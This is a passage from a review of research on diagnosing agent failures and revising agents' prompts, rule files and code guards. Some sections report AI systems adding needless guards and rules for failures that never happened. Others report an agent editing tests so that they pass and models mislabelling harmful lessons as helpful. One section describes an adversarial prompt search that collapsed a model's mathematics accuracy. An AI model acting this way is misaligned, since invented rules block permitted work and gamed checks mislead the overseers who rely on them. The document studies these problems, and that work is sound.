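Here τ is the failed trace, and *sᵢ*′⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*-th replacement that a language model proposes for step *i*. τ[*i* ← *sᵢ*′⁽ᵏ⁾] is the trace obtained by inserting that replacement and rerunning the later steps. The new trace's result is *y*, and the verifier *V* returns 1 if *y* solves task *x*. The bold **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. A step therefore scores 1 if any of its *K* replacements leads to a result that solves the task. Bonagiri and colleagues use *K* = 3.

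A shop's agent might refund 40 for an item the customer bought at 25 per cent off its list price of 40. The correct refund is 30.

| Step | Original action | Replacements and results | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | Look up the order: price 40, discount 25 per cent | Three reworded lookups return the same data, and the agent pays 40 each time | 0 |
| *s*₂ | Decide that the refund is the list price, 40 | "40 − 25 = 15" fails; "75 per cent of 40 = 30" succeeds | 1 |
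| *s*₃ | Call the refund tool with 40 | A call with 30 succeeds | 1 |
| *s*₄ | Tell the customer the refund is complete | Final step, not scored | – |

The search stops at the first success, so *s*₂ doesn't need a third replacement. Both *s*₂ and *s*₃ score 1, although the agent made the mistake at *s*₂ and the tool call at *s*₃ only carried it out. The score identifies steps where the run could have been saved, which may include steps well after the original error. A developer who acted on *s*₃ might add a check on refund amounts, while one who acted on *s*₂ might clarify the discount policy in the prompt. Either fix could be reasonable, but the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

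Taking the maximum also makes lucky successes more likely. If rerunning the later steps would fix the task one time in five regardless of the replacement, a step that did not cause the failure has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of scoring 1 after three attempts.

Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent, across school mathematics, short Python programs and two sets of web research questions. The figure overstates what the method would achieve on a live failure, for several reasons:

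- Only the Python tasks got a real rerun with tests. For the others, a language model predicted or judged the outcome. When the researchers checked 30 repairs from each research benchmark by hand, 86 to 91 per cent of those they could assess were right.
- The prompt for writing repairs included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of proposed repairs fell by 21 percentage points on one research benchmark and 6 on the other. It hardly changed in mathematics and rose by 6 points on the Python tasks.
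- On the mathematics tasks, the detailed logging that the method requires cut the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1 to 75.0 per cent. The repairs brought it back to 88.1, so there was no net gain.

The Python results also contain an arithmetical problem, since the paper lists 523 passes and 488 failures among 947 tasks.

### Is the harness at fault, or the model?

Passing runs can help locate a fault. GenProg, for example, used them to identify the lines that only a failing test reached. If an agent solves a task on some attempts and fails on others, a diagnosis system can compare the traces for recurring differences. If all the failed attempts ran the tests from the wrong folder, while the successful ones gave the full path, the likely cause is a shell tool that resets the folder between commands. The comparison needs at least one success, and two agent runs usually differ in many irrelevant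 ways, so one pair of traces is weak evidence.

Shah and Kathrotia similarly compare what the model worked out with what the harness let it do, to separate harness flaws from limits of the base model. They attribute a failure to the harness if the model identifies the right fix, or solves the task on at least one retry, but other runs fail because the edit tool rejects the format of the change, or because the harness drops an earlier instruction when it shortens the conversation or ends the run before the tests. They attribute the failure to the model if the tool calls run cleanly and the reasoning still goes wrong on every retry.

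This is a sensible rule for deciding what to try first, but it can misclassify some failures. A tool may run without errors but return misleading data, so that every retry contains the same wrong reasoning and the model looks incapable. A single success among many retries could be a lucky guess by a model that mostly can't do the task. The task or its evaluator may also be faulty, in which case neither the model nor the harness needs repair.

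Even when a failure is correctly attributed to a limit of the model, changing the harness can sometimes help. For example, a model that keeps getting long multiplications wrong will do better with a calculator.

### Rules against failures that never happened

A diagnosis can also be wrong because there was no failure to explain. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that improve harnesses would recognise when there was no failure. They built a simple board game in which every recorded move was tagged as legal or illegal. A model read 12 games and chose which of four guards, if any, to add. One guard blocked "special-rule" violations, but the only such violation in the game was an illegal castling move, which the normal move generator couldn't produce.

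The researchers ran each of five models 12 times on each of three kinds of game record. The models enabled the special-rule guard in all 60 runs on records with inserted illegal castling moves, and in none of the runs on ordinary legal games. The third set was also entirely legal, but in a few games a player moved to the same square more than once. The models enabled the guard in 15 of those 60 runs, typically explaining that repeated moves broke a rule, though no such rule existed.

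The rate averaged 25 per cent but varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 cases, in 12 runs, and two models never made the mistake. Three additional models produced two more cases in 36 runs.

The error depended on three conditions, and removing any one of them brought it to zero:

- The pattern had to resemble a familiar game rule. Repeated squares did, but other regularities, such as moves that stayed in one column, produced no cases in 180 runs.
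- The rules had to seem possibly incomplete. A note saying that the tags covered every rule eliminated the error.
- The instructions had to presuppose failure. The original prompt described the records as "failing games", and calling them "logged games" and asking only for warranted guards eliminated the error too.

Wang and colleagues then let the models work in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. They took the mention of failing games out of the prompt and told the models that the existing guards already had a perfect score. When the loop accepted any change that didn't lower the score, one of 60 harnesses had the needless guard after the first round and 11 did after the fourth. One model that had never invented a failure in the single-step test did so in 5 of its 12 loops.

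A stricter rule, which accepted only changes that improved the score, accepted the needless guard twice when it was proposed together with useful ones. A third version required the model to cite a game in which the guard would have prevented a real failure, and checked the citation. This version rejected every needless guard and still accepted the useful ones in all 60 runs.

The needless guards had no effect on the game because they reacted only to castling and never blocked a legal move. Wang and colleagues mention delay, extra code and lost specificity as drawbacks but didn't measure them. A real system could do more harm, because it would write the guard itself. For example, GLM-5.1's justification for one choice was that nobody may play the same square twice, and code that enforced this would have blocked legal moves.

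In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied lessons that agents learn from failures. Lessons that stayed in the agent's context misfired when the relevant failure was absent, and removing them improved performance. Those lessons came from real failures, so a lesson can do harm even when the original diagnosis was right.

### How often would a repair target the wrong part?

These experiments label steps or test corrections but don't record which part of the harness a developer should have changed, so they give only a rough range for how often a diagnosis points to the wrong part. On Who&When, FALAT picks a different step from the annotators in 54 per cent of the shorter runs and 71 per cent of the longer ones. Some of those answers would still lead to the right component, since neighbouring steps often use the same tool, and some of the labels are doubtful. Of the 111 DoVer tests with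 a clear result, 46 (41 per cent) refuted the hypothesis.

A system that patches a harness after reading one log, with no further check, will probably change the wrong part often, perhaps about half the time when runs are long. That accuracy is good enough to give an engineer a shortlist of places to look or to choose which corrections to test, but not to justify a permanent change.

Rerunning the agent with a correction rules out many wrong diagnoses, as DoVer's 46 refuted hypotheses show. It is much less effective at catching a correction that only treats a symptom, like the changed refund call, because the rerun still succeeds. It also can't show that a guard is unnecessary if the agent would have passed without it. To catch these problems, a repair system has to compare reruns with and without the change on several tasks, and confirm that the failure the change is meant to prevent had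 occurred.

Such tests also require an agent that developers can stop, restore and restart. Ma and colleagues had to add this ability to both agent frameworks they used, which they describe as non-trivial. Restoring the agent's messages doesn't reverse what it has done outside the program. A developer who wants to test three corrections to a failed refund needs a simulated payment service, because otherwise each test may pay the customer again.

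## How are prompts and instruction files revised after failures?

The simplest way to repair an agent is to add a line to its prompt and leave its code unchanged. The line can be written by a developer or by a language model that has read the trace. Early automated systems used such lines for a single retry. Newer ones keep them for every later run, so a wrong line can do much more damage.

### A note for the next attempt

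In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote a short note on each failed attempt, using the trace, the verdict and any earlier notes. The agent then retried the task with the note in its prompt, keeping only the last one to three notes so that the prompt stayed short.

The test used a text-based simulation of 134 household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. A common failure was that the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. With notes and up to 12 trials, the agent completed 130 tasks. A comparison agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the result.

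A note for a retry only has to suit one task. If a shop's agent refunded 40 instead of 30, the note "refund 30" would correct the retry but would be wrong for other orders. A lasting instruction has to be more general, such as "refund the price the customer paid, after discounts", and it mustn't break tasks that already worked. A successful retry doesn't show that an instruction meets either requirement. Many agents can't retry at all because their actions have already affected someone, so they can only learn from a failure through lasting changes.

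### Searching for a better prompt

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, searches for a lasting change. It needs a set of training tasks and an evaluator that returns a score and, ideally, some explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet criteria. GEPA sets some of the tasks aside for comparing prompts (the selection tasks) and then repeats five steps:

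1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the original.
2. Run the agent with that prompt on a small batch of the other training tasks and record the traces.
3. Show a model the prompt, traces, scores and evaluator's comments, and ask it for a revised prompt. If the system has several prompts, revise one at a time, in rotation.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score doesn't improve.
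5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every selection task.

When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection tasks.

In step 1, the obvious choice would be the prompt with the best average so far, but then the search tends to keep refining one idea after it has stopped paying off. GEPA instead considers every prompt that has the best score on at least one selection task. Suppose the pool contains three prompts and there are four selection tasks:

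| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.60 |
| Prompt C | 0.8 | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |

Each prompt has the top score on at least one task, since C ties with A on task 2. But A does at least as well as C on every task and better on two, so GEPA drops C. A now leads on three tasks and B on one, and GEPA picks between them at random in proportion to those counts, choosing A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B has the lowest average, but it may contain an idea for task 4 that the others lack. Its lead there could also be luck, but that would do little harm at this stage, because GEPA uses B only as a starting point and would return A if the search ended now.

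Agrawal and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing a prompt on four benchmarks, using a small model, Qwen3 8B. GEPA's rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while the greedy method, which always chooses the best prompt, raised it to 54.9. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the greedy method scored 30.4, below the original prompt's 36.9.

The main experiments cover six benchmarks in mathematics, question answering, fact checking, instruction following and privacy. MIPROv2 is an earlier method that tunes instructions and worked examples together, and GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

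| Average score | Original prompts | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 58.7 | – | 65.2 |

GRPO outscored GEPA on one benchmark, the AIME mathematics competition, by 38 to 32. GRPO used 24,000 runs on every benchmark, whereas GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, averaging 3,936. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs includes only the runs before GEPA found its best prompt. On IFBench, GEPA found that prompt after 678 runs but continued searching until 3,593. Counting all runs, GEPA used about 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO.

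Some of the starting prompts left a lot of room for improvement. One question-answering system searches a document collection twice, and its original prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. GEPA's version fills most of a page, with instructions to search for whatever the first search missed. In its example, if the first search found the population of one parish but the question is about the wider region, the second query should search for the region. Gains have been smaller on long agent tasks, such as those in the HarnessFix comparison, where a run can fail for many reasons that a prompt can't fix.

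### A playbook that grows

Rewriting a whole prompt can also erase lessons from earlier rounds. In an AppWorld example from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrote an agent's entire memory after each task. At step 60 the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no memory.

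ACE keeps a "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, an identifier, and two counters for how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. One model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it, the Reflector draws lessons from the trace, and the Curator turns those lessons into new or revised entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, so one bad rewrite can't erase the rest. Another step removes near-duplicates.

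On AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the base model, ACE raised the average of the benchmark's four scores from 42.4 to 59.4 in 357 runs, while GEPA reached 46.4 in 1,434. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues withheld the correct answers during training, ACE still reached 57.2, because errors from the code the agent ran revealed much about what had gone wrong. A later system, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also revises the procedure for writing the playbook, and reportedly needs 4.8 times fewer runs than ACE.

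ACE did worse where feedback was poor. In one financial task, which involves labelling items in company reports, a wrong label doesn't produce an error message. When ACE learned during the test without the correct labels, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent.

Pass-or-fail feedback can also lead agents to write harmful rules. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), an agent on AppWorld learned only whether it had passed, not which check had failed. It wrote some rules that required submitting an answer with `complete_task` even for tasks that expected none, which the study describes as rules for an imagined validator. Following them made the agent fail more often. When it could see which tests had failed, it wrote no such rules. Two of the three models in the study also mostly tagged their harmful lessons as helpful, so a system that relied on those tags would have kept them.

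### A harder test for learned lessons

In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) tested ACE-style learning in a setting where the agent meets each task only once. Hu first tried to improve ACE on AppWorld by giving the part that writes the lessons its own lasting memory. Neither of two versions reliably beat the ACE-style baseline. With a smaller base model, the added memory made the playbook much larger and the results worse.

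Hu then moved to Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across varied tools, and found no consistent improvement over agents that didn't learn. AppWorld suits a playbook because its tasks are related and reuse the same interfaces, so a lesson about an interface soon becomes useful. On a more varied benchmark, a correct lesson may never apply again. The agents may still have had things to learn, though. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced Toolathlon, describes models that failed to make full use of their tools unless someone explained in detail how and when to use them.

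The experiment couldn't show why the lessons hadn't helped, so Hu built an automated audit that examined traces and benchmark files for 74 frequently failed tasks. The audit reported problems with the benchmark for all 74 tasks, and for 35 it also reported problems with the agent that the evidence supported. Faulty tasks can mislead an agent that learns from its score, because the agent can do the work properly, receive a failing score, and write a rule against what it did.

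These figures can't show how common faulty tasks are on Toolathlon as a whole. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have a broken checker that fails every agent. All 20 will be among the most frequently failed tasks, so an audit of that group will find a rate of faulty tasks much higher than 20 per cent. The figures also don't show that the benchmark's problems caused the failures, or that ACE would have helped if someone had fixed those problems. A task can have an ambiguous instruction and still fail because the agent called the wrong tool. The other 39 tasks may also involve agent mistakes that the audit didn't find.

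### Why instruction files keep growing

Many software projects keep a similar playbook for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's harness loads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) describes these files as a way to pass on norms that human contributors learn through code review. Both people and agents edit the files, often adding a rule after something goes wrong.

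Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 public repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of removals happened in rewrites that deleted at least three quarters of a file at once. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, growth resumed at 4.8 per cent per commit (a saved set of edits), up from 2.8 per cent before the rewrite.

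He says this happens because an instruction is easy to add but hard to remove safely once nobody remembers why it is there. Testing the file without that instruction isn't enough, because two instructions may prevent the same mistake. Removing either one then has no visible effect, but removing both brings the mistake back. A complete test would have to cover every combination of instructions, and a file with 39 instructions has about 550 billion combinations.

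Chakrabarti models the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction of age *a*, measured in commits, as:

h(*a*) ≈ ρ(*a*) × s(*a*)

Here ρ(*a*) is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(*a*) is the chance that the instruction is surplus. In the repositories, deletions became less likely as instructions aged, whereas they should become more likely if instructions mainly went out of date. The decline fits a model in which half the remaining reasons are lost every 3.1 commits. Under that model, maintainers would never delete about 74.5 per cent of instructions individually, so a project that adds four per commit would keep about three of them until the next wholesale rewrite. The pattern is consistent with forgotten reasons but doesn't prove that forgetting causes the growth.

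Limiting the length of one instruction file may not stop the instructions from growing overall. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer capped one project's main rule file after it had grown to 3,543 words. That file shrank to 1,435 words, but rules moved into other files. The total rose from 4,921 words on the first day to 15,122 on day 41, even though the developer had cut it by a third during that time. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports a set of behavioural rules that levelled off at 18, but that project covered only 11 work sessions.

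Chakrabarti's remedy is to store a comment with each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it and whether the instruction helped. The model that maintains the file sees the comments, but the one that does the work doesn't. He tested this on writing tasks with hidden requirements, such as the number of paragraphs, where one model had to work out the instructions from reports of another's failures. After 51 rounds, prompts maintained without comments had 211 per cent more instructions than the reference set, and those with comments had 1 per cent more. With either kind of prompt, the writing met 44 per cent of the requirements, compared with about 86 per cent with the reference instructions.

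In a small test on real instruction files, compliance was 42.1 per cent with the original files, 44.2 per cent after pruning with reconstructed comments, and 37.6 per cent after pruning without them. The comments seem to help mainly by preventing harmful deletions. Even so, Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and not pruning instructions that matter for safety.

### Do prohibitions work better than advice?

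The harm done by a long file is less clear. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code between 0 and 50 rules and found no decline in the number of tasks it solved. The median file in Chakrabarti's sample falls within that range. But a long file could still make the agent less likely to follow each rule without affecting whether its code passes the tests.

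Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the content of the rules mattered. They chose 58 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent solved on some attempts but not others, and ran each task once under each of eight conditions. The agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks without a rule file and 63.8 per cent with carefully chosen rules. It did equally well with rule files drawn at random from other projects. The researchers suggest that having rules makes the agent more careful, regardless of their content.

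This effect may not exist. In their next experiment, which used the same number of selected tasks, the agent solved 60.3 per cent without any rules. Against that baseline, at least four of the seven kinds of rule file would show no gain. All seven comparisons in the first experiment used the same set of runs without rules, so if those runs scored low by chance, every kind of file could look useful. Other evidence is mixed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which instruction files tended to reduce task success and raised costs by over 20 per cent, while research that Chakrabarti cites found that agents ran faster with them.

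The comparison between prohibitions and advice comes from a further experiment with 18 rules and 35 tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed one rule at a time and counted a change of more than 5 percentage points, which here means at least two tasks:

| Effect of removing the rule | Rules |
|---|---|
| Fewer tasks solved | Don't refactor unrelated code; don't add dependencies; don't change unrelated files |
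| More tasks solved | Read the test files; follow the code style; handle edge cases; preserve compatibility |
| Little or no change | The other 11 |

All the rules that helped were prohibitions, and all those that hurt told the agent to do something. The rule against refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) had the largest effect: without it, the agent solved about seven fewer tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even this result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules, and that the overall pattern disappears if a rule must change the score by at least 10 points to count as helping or hurting.

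The three useful prohibitions also all keep the change small. SWE-bench tasks usually need a narrow fix, so a positive instruction such as "change only the code this bug requires" might work just as well. Separating the effect of wording from that of content would require an experiment that phrases the same requirement both ways. For now, the result is a reason to test instructions that create extra work, but not to rewrite every rule as a prohibition.

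A prohibition also needs limits. Suppose an agent edits a failing test so that it passes. A rule against editing tests would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from updating a test when the requirements change. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules from failed traces, therefore requires each rule to offer a clear alternative and allow legitimate work. It merges similar rules only when the merged rule would block nothing more than the originals did, and it keeps their exceptions.

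### Why a written rule doesn't enforce anything

An instruction file reaches the model as text. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a message after the system prompt, with a note to follow it exactly. The model generates its next action from all the text it is given, including the user's request, earlier steps and files it has opened. A rule in the file makes some actions more likely and others less likely, but it cannot stop the harness from carrying out a forbidden action that the model still proposes.

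Written rules can have a very strong influence on what agents do. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) asked agents to add code to a project where all the existing code followed the opposite of the desired convention. The agents used the desired convention in none of 60 runs without guidance, 38 with only a code example, and 59 with a written rule. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested eight mostly small models on many different rules and found more modest effects. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 percentage points.

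According to *ContextCov* (2026), an agent may break a written rule because the model doesn't take the rule into account, or because it gives priority to finishing the task or copying nearby code. Research cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) found that compliance also declines as an agent writes more code in a session. Unrelated text in a prompt can also cause failures. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The result kept the original instructions and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

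Suppose a rule against refunds above 100 cuts the share of the shop agent's refunds that break the limit from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A shop that handles 20,000 refunds would still pay out about 20 that it shouldn't. A check on the amount in the payment code would block all of them, as long as every refund passes through it. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, tested code changes also did better than prompt revisions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that a rules file worked only as advice, while an enforced gate blocked every attempt to cross a security boundary.

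ContextCov turns written rules into executable checks where it can. If a project bans a particular build command, for example, a program can detect that command before it runs. No general test can check whether an agent has handled every edge case, so an instruction like "Handle edge cases" usually has to stay in the prompt.

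## How are an agent's tools, checks and workflows rewritten after failures?

A check written in code can enforce a rule that a prompt only states, but someone has to write and test the code. Several systems automate this by having a language model write the new guard, hook or control loop, then rerunning the agent to test whether it helps. This works best where the environment reports every mistake precisely, as in a board game.

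### Code that rules out illegal moves

In a chess competition between language models, 78 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses were due to illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write a program to prevent such moves. Their method is program synthesis in nearly the same sense as Sketch, because a generator writes candidate programs and the game provides counterexamples.

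Each candidate contains two Python functions. `propose_action()` suggests a move, and `is_legal_action()` judges whether a move is legal. The search repeats five steps:

1. Run the candidate in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 moves, and stop a copy if the program crashes or makes an illegal move.
2. Pick up to five of the failed moves and have a model combine the error messages.
3. Give the errors and the code to a model, which writes a new version. If `is_legal_action()` approved an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it rejected the move, only `propose_action()` needs work.
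4. Add the new version to a tree, under the version it came from, and score it by its share of legal moves.
5. Choose which version to refine next, or stop if one has reached 100 per cent or time has run out.

Step 5 uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to refine. The search keeps a probability distribution over how promising each version is, draws one random value from each distribution, and refines the version with the highest draw. It usually picks versions with good scores, but it sometimes picks one it has hardly tried, because that version's distribution is wide. This keeps the search from putting all its effort into one idea.

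In most of the experiments, the language model proposes a move, the finished code checks it with `is_legal_action()`, and if the move is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning.

Lou and colleagues tested this on 145 one- and two-player text games, including chess, Sudoku and blackjack. They removed the lists of available moves that some games print, because the code could have copied them. The search took 14.5 rounds on average, but 64 for chess. In new test games, every move was legal across ten runs of 1,000 moves for each game.

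Playing legally also helped the model win. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its guard won 56.3 per cent of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2 per cent. In 16 one-player games, the guard raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, above Pro's 0.707.

The researchers also used the search to write complete programs for playing the one-player games, scoring candidates on reward as well as the legality of their moves. The search took 89.4 rounds on average. The resulting programs earned an average reward of 0.870 without calling a language model during play, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. However, GPT-5.2 did better in five of the games, worse in three and the same in eight.

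Games are an unusually easy case. The game engine judges each move immediately, so nobody has to work out which of many steps caused a failure. It can also be restarted at will to produce as many counterexamples as the search needs. By contrast, if a shop's agent refunds 110 against a limit of 100, the payment service accepts the request without an error, because the limit is in the shop's policy and not in the payment software. Lou and colleagues left out nine games played in free-form text, such as Mafia, where the rules don't define a fixed set of moves.

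Even for games, a perfect test score doesn't prove that a guard is correct. If the 10,000 test moves in a game were independent, a guard that let through an average of 3 illegal moves per 10,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. The score also counts only illegal moves, so a chess guard that wrongly rejected castling could reach 100 per cent. The legality score can't show whether the guards blocked useful moves, but the better results in actual play suggest that they didn't block many.

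### Patching recurring failures

Most agent tasks are evaluated only at the end. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model use these evaluations to improve its own harness. The system gives each failed run three labels: what the evaluator rejected, what part the agent's behaviour played in the failure, and the general habit behind that behaviour. It groups runs only if all three labels match. Two runs that timed out can therefore be in different groups, for example if one agent kept repeating a failed command and the other explored files without starting work.

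The same model that failed the tasks then proposes several edits, each of which addresses one group and changes as little as possible. The model can edit only certain parts of the harness, such as the instructions for starting, checking and recovering from errors, the set of helper agents, and the limits on tool use. Shah and Kathrotia describe the edits as patches to hooks, which are pieces of code that run before a turn, after a tool call or before the agent stops. In the published examples, though, most edits are sentences that the harness adds to the model's instructions, and a few are code that decides when to add such a sentence.

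An edit has to pass a simple rule:

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0

Δ₁ is the change in the number of passes on the tasks whose failures were in the model's input, and Δ₂ is the change on a second set of tasks whose traces were not. An edit that gains three passes on the first set and loses one on the second fails the rule, even though the total rises. HarnessFix, by contrast, allows a limited number of regressions.

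The rule rejects edits that lower the score on either set, but it can accept an edit that scored well by chance. Each harness gets two attempts at every task, and the results vary between runs. An edit with no effect has roughly an even chance of matching or beating the old score on each set, so it would pass about a quarter of the time or slightly more. The system merges the edits that pass, and the published algorithm adopts the merged harness without testing it first. The next round of runs measures the merged harness, but only as the new baseline.

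The table shows pass rates on the second set. Zhang and colleagues call these tasks held-out, but they are validation tasks because their results help decide which edits are kept. There was no separate test set, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

| Base model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (21 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (33 tasks) | AppWorld (90 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
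| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

All nine scores rose, but the gains varied widely. GLM-5 had one more success in 66 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, while its AppWorld score nearly doubled.

Many failures on AppWorld happened because agents read only part of a long list or gave `complete_task()` an answer when the task was only to do something. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 had to collect shares of a dinner bill. It stopped before reading all the relevant transactions and requested money from all seven people, although four had already paid. With a patched harness that included an instruction to read every page, it requested money only from the three who had not paid.

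For Qwen3.5, the final AppWorld harness contained two additions to the prompt, one for each habit, and the score over both sets of tasks rose from 22.5 to 52.2 per cent. Prompt edits alone did little to improve AppWorld scores in the HarnessFix experiments, but those used a different model and starting harness. A prompt edit can help a great deal if the agent lacks one simple fact about its environment, such as when to leave an answer blank.

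### Training a model to write patches

Self-Harness records its past edits, but the model that proposes them never gets better at the job. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, train a separate model to write patches, while the agent's base model stays fixed. This editor, which has 9 billion parameters, reads a batch of failed runs and writes Python code for up to four hooks:

- before the first step, to add general guidance;
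- before each decision, to add a message that depends on the current situation;
- after the model proposes an action but before it takes effect, to block the action or, in some environments, replace it;
- after the environment responds, to suggest a way to recover or, in some environments, choose the next action.

The editor first learns from 877 patches that GPT-5.5 wrote, all of which ran properly and didn't lower the agent's score. Reinforcement learning follows. The editor writes eight patches for the same batch of failures, and the system installs each one separately and reruns every task in the batch, including those the agent had already solved. A patch's reward is the average change in score:

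r = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Rᵢᴾ − Rᵢ⁰)

Here n is the number of tasks, Rᵢ⁰ is the score on task i without the patch, and Rᵢᴾ is the score with it. Suppose the agent solved four tasks out of ten. If a patch fixes three others but breaks one, the agent now solves six and the reward is 0.2. A patch that doesn't run gets zero, and one that lowers the average score gets a negative reward. Training makes patches like the better ones in each group of eight more likely, and those like the worse ones less likely.

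This reward is used to train the editor but not to screen its patches afterwards. In the method Shao and colleagues describe, a new patch only has to pass a validity check before it is installed. Their discussion also mentions keeping only patches that help on a rerun, which would be a much stricter rule.

The tests used a simulated web shop (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and database queries (DBBench), with Qwen3.5-9B as the base model:

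| Success rate | WebShop | ALFWorld | DBBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 31.2 | 40.6 | 61.0 | 44.3 |
| Patches by GLM-5.2, the best untrained editor | 36.0 | 45.0 | 65.3 | 48.8 |
| Patches by the trained editor | 42.2 | 53.2 | 65.3 | 53.6 |

In these tests, the patched agent repeated the same tasks whose failures the editor had seen. A separate experiment tested patches on new tasks. Each editor saw ten failures per benchmark and wrote one patch, which the researchers tried on the other 1,270 tasks. The trained editor's patches raised success by 8.9 percentage points on average over three repetitions. Patches from two much larger untrained models lowered it, by 4.3 points for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new tasks still came from the three benchmarks on which the editor had trained.

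Retraining the agent's base model on 2,515 successful runs helped more than the patches did, raising the average to 59.2 per cent. Patches from an editor trained for the retrained model then raised the average to 64.2 per cent. A team that can retrain its model may therefore still benefit from repairing the harness.

One WebShop task asked for a black-brown hairpiece for under $40. The agent found a suitable product but tried to buy it without choosing a colour. A patch blocked the purchase and returned a message to choose a matching option first, which the agent did. Like the refund guard, the patch could check its rule from a few visible facts, here the price and the selected options. On WebShop, switching off the hook that checks actions cut success from 41.6 to 31.5 per cent, about the same as with no patch. On ALFWorld, the hook that runs after the environment responds mattered most.

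### Searching over whole harnesses

Another approach, used by two earlier systems, starts from the agent's overall design and searches over workflows, the arrangements of steps and model calls that carry out a task. According to *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) has a model program new agents using earlier discoveries, and AFlow searches over workflow graphs. Shah and Kathrotia point out that such searches don't change how each agent works internally, including how it shortens its history and what it checks before stopping. For a shop, a workflow search might add an agent to review refunds, but it wouldn't repair a payment tool that hides its error messages.

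Meta-Harness can rewrite all of this code. Its proposer, the coding agent Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, uses ordinary command-line tools to search a folder that holds the source code, scores and traces of every harness tried so far. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. The proposer then writes new harnesses. The system checks that they fit the required interface, runs them on a set of search tasks and stores the results in the folder. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

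The system keeps a harness in the folder even if it scores worse than its predecessor, where the proposer can learn from it. At the end, the system returns the harnesses with the best trade-offs, for example between accuracy and the amount of text the model reads. It leaves out a harness if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

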